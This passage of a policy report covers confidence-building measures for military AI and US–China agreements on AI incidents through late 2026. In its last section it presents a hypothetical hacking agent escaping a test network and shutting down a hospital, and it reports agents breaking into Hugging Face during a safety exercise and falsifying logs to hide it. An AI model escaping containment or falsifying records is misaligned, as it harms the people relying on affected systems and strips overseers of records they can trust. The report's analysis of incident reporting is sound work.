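- Neither side would blind the other's navigation sensors or jam its control link in peacetime.

Several of these changes appear in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of uncrewed ships and aircraft in the Pacific. It recommends amending existing agreements between the United States and China instead of negotiating a new one. The United States and allies such as Japan and Australia would first declare that they will follow the rules themselves. The United States would then propose a short version of the rules to China, and a fuller one later. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, is also developing rules for autonomous civilian ships.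 In early 2024 it planned voluntary guidance for 2025 and binding rules for 2028, but it has since postponed the binding rules to the 2030s.

CNAS favours rules whose breach other states could see:

| Usually possible to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and course | Whether a person or a program is in control |
| Lights, markings and broadcasts | When the craft is programmed to fire |
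| Visible weapons | Whether it carries a nuclear weapon |
| Whether it follows the rules in routine encounters | How many craft are in an area |

Horowitz and Scharre suggest, as one measure, that a state could announce that its autonomous craft will fire only if someone fires at them first. If every state did this and kept its word, nobody would have a reason to shoot. But an opponent could not check how the craft were programmed before a crisis, and the craft might mistake a flare or a collision for an attack.

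Under the CNAS plan, either side could suspend any of the rules at any time, except a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft. This would make an agreement easier to reach but might leave it useless in a crisis, though a formal suspension would at least warn the other side. Rules also do little to prevent deliberate interference. In March 2023 a Russian fighter harassed an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea until the two collided and the drone crashed. CNAS doubts that any agreement would have prevented this.

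Governments could also agree to keep autonomous craft out of the most dangerous areas. India and China have tried something similar on their disputed border, where agreements from 1996 and 2005 discourage the use of firearms. When their soldiers fought there in June 2020, they used fists and clubs. At least 24 men died, but the toll might have been much higher with guns. At sea, governments may refuse such a ban because withdrawing a patrol could look like giving up a claim. A ban would be easiest to agree on where both sides already accept that the area is in dispute.

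### Forged messages

In March 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The forgery was crude, and Zelensky quickly denied it, but a more convincing one could do harm before anyone denied it.

One of the two technical remedies Shoker and colleagues discuss is for a government to attach a cryptographic signature to its videos. The government makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. If a government signs everything it releases, an unsigned order to surrender looks suspicious. But an honest mistake then becomes more dangerous, as with notices of troop movements, because people may ignore a real message that an official forgot to sign.

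A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company adds to the images or text its model produces, so that others can recognise them as artificial. Watermarks are easier to defeat than signatures. Ordinary image compression removes some of them, and rewording can remove them from text. A forger can also add a watermark to a genuine photograph to make real evidence of an attack look fake. Governments that want to hide their part in a disinformation campaign will not use watermarks. They are likely to promise, at most, to label AI-generated material in their own diplomacy.

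### AI in nuclear command

The simplest proposal for nuclear forces is a promise that people will make every decision to launch. This would rule out a "dead hand" that fires automatically after an attack. Outsiders could not inspect the launch system to confirm that a state was keeping the promise. Horowitz and Scharre think the lack of verification matters less here than in most agreements, because states would probably sign only if the promise already matched their practice, and those that kept it would lose little if another state cheated.

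However, a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might refuse to promise to give up automatic retaliation. Without it, the state may feel more pressure to launch as soon as it receives a warning. The promise could then make a false alarm more dangerous, unless the state has another way to ensure it can retaliate.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest banning nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed bombers, submarines and other launchers that are meant to return. Missiles would be exempt. As far as they knew in 2021, no state had such launchers in service, and it is easier to give up a weapon that nobody has yet. But foreign officers could not easily tell whether an uncrewed submarine carried a nuclear warhead, and US policy is not to discuss which of its ships and aircraft carry nuclear weapons.

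The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, studied confidence-building measures for AI for the US State Department. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) describe a tabletop exercise in which policy experts and AI researchers advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. AI's role grew over the rounds, from combining sensor data to advising on decisions and finally helping to choose targets. In one round, an enemy attacked the advisory system.

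The players trusted human advisers more than machines, the opposite of automation bias. They worried that an enemy had corrupted the data and that rivals had skipped testing their own systems. They largely accepted a program for reducing casualties but argued over one that estimated the risk of escalation. Some wanted to leave the AI running during the crisis without acting on its advice, to see how accurate it was. Others suggested telling the adversary that the systems were still experimental. This might calm a rival who feared automated escalation, but the rival would have no way to confirm it.

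The measures from the study fall into four groups: limits on where AI is used, shared safety standards, better crisis communication, and training for officials. Wehsener and colleagues rank them by how much effort and international cooperation each requires.

| Aim | Least effort | Most effort |
|---|---|---|
| Limit AI in nuclear command | A general says his country will not build a dead hand | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement |
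| Test nuclear systems properly | An official promises national standards | States agree on common standards, with inspections |
| Explain an AI incident | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message | American, Russian and Chinese leaders share a hotline |
| Respond to an AI emergency | One agency sets up a response team | Several countries' teams work together |

The scale measures difficulty rather than usefulness, and a quick message from an ambassador could help more in a crisis than a treaty still under negotiation. For long-term promises, the easier measures are also easier to fake, because a general's statement does not bind his successor. Participants in the 2023 workshop warned that one of three major military powers might exploit communication between the other two, which would be a problem for a three-way hotline.

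### How could anyone check software?

Software is harder to inspect than tanks because its owner can copy it to a thousand drones, change it overnight or show inspectors a weaker version. Miotto adds that experts do not yet agree on how to test whether military AI will behave as its designers intended. Even an honest state that opened its code to inspectors might be unable to prove that the code was safe.

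Disclosure can also help an enemy. If a state reports that its drone mistook a school bus for a missile launcher, a rival learns that it could disguise its launchers as buses. A state can reduce this danger by reporting what happened but not why. That may be enough to show that an incident was an accident, but it will not help other armies avoid the same fault.

Governments may not have the information they would need to share. Private companies build most foundation models and often discover what a model can do only after training it. A government cannot give reliable assurances about a system its officials do not understand. Shoker and colleagues therefore think companies will have to carry out many of the measures. But companies have commercial secrets to protect, and a rival government may not believe that a company is independent of the state.

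Governments can share procedures instead of code. A ministry can publish the tests a weapon must pass, the kinds of weapon that need special approval, and the name of the official who gives it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does part of this. Such disclosure reveals few technical secrets, and it lets outsiders ask whether the official followed the rules, though it doesn't let them check.

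States can also judge a system by its behaviour. Other navies can watch an uncrewed boat's course even though they can't read its program. Observation works best for frequent events. If observers see 50 encounters without a fault, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the boat fails less than about 6 per cent of the time. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 faultless encounters, and they might have to start again after a software update. Observation can therefore expose a boat that often breaks the rules, but it provides little evidence about rare failures in a crisis.

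A third reply is to check the hardware. Large AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which states can count and trace more easily than code. Participants in the nuclear study suggested tracking where chips go and licensing companies that sell computing power. They also mentioned zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that could let a state prove a program had passed a test without revealing the program. In 2025 researchers proposed building security features into the chips, attaching monitoring devices to them, and using inspectors and whistle-blowers to catch what the devices missed. Much of this technology was still being researched, and nobody had tested it against a government determined to cheat.

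Hardware checks suit large data centres much better than weapons, because a finished program can run on a small chip inside a drone, far from any monitored building. Shoker and colleagues point out that better algorithms and freely available models let people do more with fewer controlled chips. China may also resist such checks. According to CNAS, it tends to think that inspections favour the stronger side and that trust should come first, whereas Western governments usually see inspections as a way to create trust.

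### Should AI researchers lead?

During the Cold War, governments relied on physicists to explain which limits on nuclear weapons they could verify. At the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, scientists from both blocs discussed arms control when their governments would not. Wehsener and colleagues want a similar body of experts for AI. In their exercise, the AI researchers questioned whether the invented systems were realistic, but the policy experts could not judge this. The researchers also used "explainable" to refer to a technical method for examining a model, while the policy experts used it to refer to an expert who could tell them how the model had reached its answer.

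A proposal from June 2026 goes further and is that AI researchers should help lead arms control, not just advise diplomats. The case is strongest for verification, since diplomats cannot design a zero-knowledge proof or tell whether a rival's test is easy to pass. Earlier controls on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons offer some guidance on separating permitted from forbidden uses of a technology that has both civilian and military uses. Researchers from rival countries can also meet unofficially and explore ideas without committing their governments.

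Their independence is less certain, because many leading AI researchers work for companies that sell to armed forces or would have to bear the cost of inspections. Some cannot speak freely about their employer's models or their country's weapons. They also have no special knowledge of how a foreign general will interpret a drone's behaviour. For the boats at the reef, engineers could design a reliable signal that a boat has lost its link, but naval officers would have to say whether they would hold fire on seeing it.

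## What have governments agreed about military AI and AI incidents?

Governments have adopted few of these proposals, mostly the ones that required the fewest concessions. Since 2023 they have endorsed declarations on military AI and passed resolutions at the United Nations, and in 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. None of these commitments is legally binding or gives one state the right to inspect another's systems. Most of them state a government's intentions, which its rivals cannot check.

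| Agreement | Who accepted it | Main commitment | What other states can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia | Test military AI, train its users, oversee risky uses | Whatever each state chooses to publish |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing |
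| UN resolution 79/239, December 2024 | 159 states, with Russia and North Korea against | Apply international law to military AI | The views that states submit |
| Summit document, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China | 20 principles for responsible use | Whatever each state chooses to share |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Communicate about AI incidents | Possibly the details in each message |
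| US–China understanding, November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, by the American account | Involve people in major military decisions | Nothing |

### Declarations, resolutions and summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it agree to review whether new AI weapons comply with international law, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and test each system for the tasks it will perform. They also agree to train users to recognise a system's limits and avoid automation bias, and to make sure they can switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

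The declaration's members promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry it out, but each decides what is appropriate. China can read what American officials publish, but it has made no matching promise under the declaration, so American planners learn nothing through it in return. The first version called for human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version left this out.

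The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI in December 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea led the drafting, and the United States and China both voted for it. In the resolution, states affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use, and asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect their views on its risks and benefits. Guterres later presented the resolution as an important first step, according to Marijan (2025) in *Trust by Design?*. But it does not call on states to share facts about their own systems. Marijan points out that most public knowledge of the AI decision support used in recent wars comes from journalists.

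The Assembly has also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons and, in December 2025, on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia voted against the nuclear resolution, although both have said elsewhere that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They may accept the principle but not want other states to define it.

Support from the two leading AI powers has fallen at the summits on responsible military AI. In The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint that included human control over nuclear use. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country endorsed the outcome, *Pathways to Action*. Its supporters included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, the Netherlands and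 Ukraine.

The 35 supporters accept that people are responsible for what AI weapons do, and they favour clear chains of command, thorough testing and training. They also agree to share information about their national oversight where this is consistent with national security, so each state can withhold what its rivals would most like to know. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, blamed other governments' decision not to support the document on a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want limits but fear holding back while their rivals do not. The document contains no binding limits, which makes his explanation less convincing. Strained relations between Washington and its European allies probably also contributed.

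### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no joint text, but both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. It was the first such statement between the two countries.

Neither government explained what human control requires. A president who approved a program's recommendation within minutes would still have made the decision, even if no one had checked it. Outsiders cannot see how either country's commanders use such programs, so the statement would reassure only people who already believed that neither side wanted an automatic launch system.

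### The September 2026 agreement

Under President Trump, the US and China took up AI as part of their trade negotiations. Trump and Xi discussed regulating AI at a summit in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the September meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump's administration. Biden's officials had held one such meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the September talks took place during a round of trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report.

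Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. On the last day, 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. China published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
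| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference could matter if the two sides disagreed about what the channel covers. Target-recognition software in a cheap drone is clearly AI, but an American official might argue that it is not super intelligence and that its failures don't require a message.

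Neither government announced who would run the channel, when it would open or which incidents it would cover. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned AI agents getting out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). Both governments want to prevent such incidents, so these are more promising subjects than American patrols near China's coast.

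### Which incidents would count?

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The state that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Officers on both sides could tell when the rule applied and who had to act. An AI incident is harder to define. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asking whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count.

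Analysts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

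Each reporting threshold has a drawback. Suppose agents made 200 unauthorised entries a year, two of which caused serious harm. If governments reported every entry, officials would receive about four messages a week, nearly all about entries that caused no serious harm, and might stop reading them carefully. If governments reported only serious harm, officials would receive two messages a year, but both would arrive after the damage had begun. As a compromise, governments could report any entry into hospitals, power grids or military networks, whether or not it had done harm yet.

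Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to explain an accident and to warn of an attack by criminals, but it is unlikely to announce an attack it ordered itself. She thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Chinese commentators have asked similar questions. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the talks in a post that Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished. The account wanted the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what would happen if one side failed to report. According to the post, there was too little time in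 September to deal with such details.

To notify each other of AI incidents, the United States and China would first have to learn of them. Triolo said both would need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff to handle the reports, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutes. It is unclear whether Trump would support a reporting rule. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After meeting Xi in November he said both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

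On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not mention this, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A shared test would be more informative than a general promise of safety, because each side could run it on its own models and judge how demanding it was. Each side would still have to trust the other's reported results.

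### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two different rules, first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

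The first rule prohibits much more than the second. If a commander approves an offensive and an autonomous drone later selects a truck to attack, that breaks the first rule but perhaps not the second. An automatic defence that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order would also break the first rule. Both countries' warships carry weapons that can do this, so the leaders probably meant something closer to the second, narrower rule.

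VOA later reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account named no limits on military systems. Bessent's version covers many more weapons than the 2024 statement did, but the evidence that China accepted it is weaker, because both governments put the 2024 commitment in writing.

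An operator can also satisfy a rule that requires only human involvement while exercising little judgement. Marijan cites press reports that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system recommended, often only to confirm that the target was a man. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders cannot tell how typical this was.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies. He thought commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions people must make. A useful definition might specify which officer has to approve a strike, what evidence that officer must see and how long the review must last.

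UDN reports that the two sides confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue, due after the summit, for 27 November, with preparations under way through the trade talks. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. Staffing and reporting thresholds for the incident channel were therefore still undecided shortly before the round.

### An AI agent disrupts a hospital

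The political scientist Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, warned that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that an AI intrusion is not a deliberate attack. A hypothetical case shows what the new channel would have to do. An American company is testing an agent on hacking tasks when it escapes from the test network. At 3 p.m. in Shanghai, which is 2 a.m. in Washington, the agent locks the laboratory and scheduling systems of a large hospital. Surgeons postpone operations, and ambulances take patients elsewhere.

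The hospital's staff notice within minutes, but to them it looks like the work of criminals or a foreign government. The company's engineers could identify the agent, but they may not know that it has escaped. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. VOA adds that the agents falsified logs to hide what they had done, so a company needs records that its agents cannot alter.

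Because the two countries have different reporting rules, Washington could also learn of an incident later than Beijing. Under Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025, an organisation must report a serious cyber incident within four hours, or within one hour if it operates critical infrastructure. In the United States, California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. An outage that injures nobody might not count as a critical safety incident.

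Chinese officials could therefore trace the attack to American computers before any American official has heard of it. If they ask about it over the channel, the American duty officer should not deny responsibility, but should say that the government does not yet know who is responsible, is asking companies to check their agents, and will reply by a stated time.

Once the company has reported the escape, American officials have to decide whether to tell China. Without an agreed threshold for doing so, they may spend hours consulting lawyers and intelligence agencies. The company may fear lawsuits, and the agencies may not want to reveal how the agent broke in, because Chinese hackers could copy the method. Triolo thought how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two governments protect such information. The governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on a short list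 of facts that officials may send without further approval.

The most useful facts are those that the hospital can compare with its own records.

| What the message contains | How Chinese investigators could check it |
|---|---|
| When the agent entered, and which account it used | Compare this with the hospital's logs |
| The internet addresses it used | Look for them in records of network traffic |
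| Programs it left behind | Search the hospital's computers |
| When the company shut it down | See whether the intrusion stops |
| How to unlock the systems | Try the method on one computer |
| Other Chinese networks it entered | Ask their operators to look |
| An assurance that nobody ordered the attack | No direct way to check |

The message should also name an engineer who can answer questions and say when the next update will come.

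Suppose that Chinese officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. The United States would deny responsibility after nearly all accidents and nearly all deliberate attacks, so a bare denial is weak evidence. If it would issue a denial after 95 per cent of accidents and 90 per cent of attacks, receiving one lowers the estimate only to 29 per cent. A detailed message that proves correct is stronger evidence, because an attacker who sent one would give up its access to the hospital and expose its tools. If officials would expect such a message after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, receiving it lowers the estimate to 5 per cent. If none comes, the estimate rises to 66 per cent, even if the reason is that the company has not noticed the escape.

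The list of other networks matters because an attacker might sacrifice one intrusion to protect a more valuable one. If investigators later found the same agent in a power station that the message had left out, they would have good reason to doubt the rest of the message.

The message then has to reach someone who can use it. Trade officials have led the talks so far. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that when a reporter asked about the dialogue's first meeting on 8 October, China's foreign ministry referred the question to the responsible department. The hospital's engineers need the technical details within minutes, and China's military leaders need to know that the intrusion is probably an accident, especially during a crisis. If the message waits in a commerce official's inbox until the next working day, it could arrive too late to help either group.

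The channel would be less useful if the agent ran on a model that anyone can download. An unknown person could operate it on rented computers in a third country, and the model's developer would have no logs to examine and no way to shut it down. Washington and Beijing could still exchange internet addresses and ask the computers' owner to disconnect them. But neither could assure the other that the agent had stopped, because its operator might be running other copies elsewhere.
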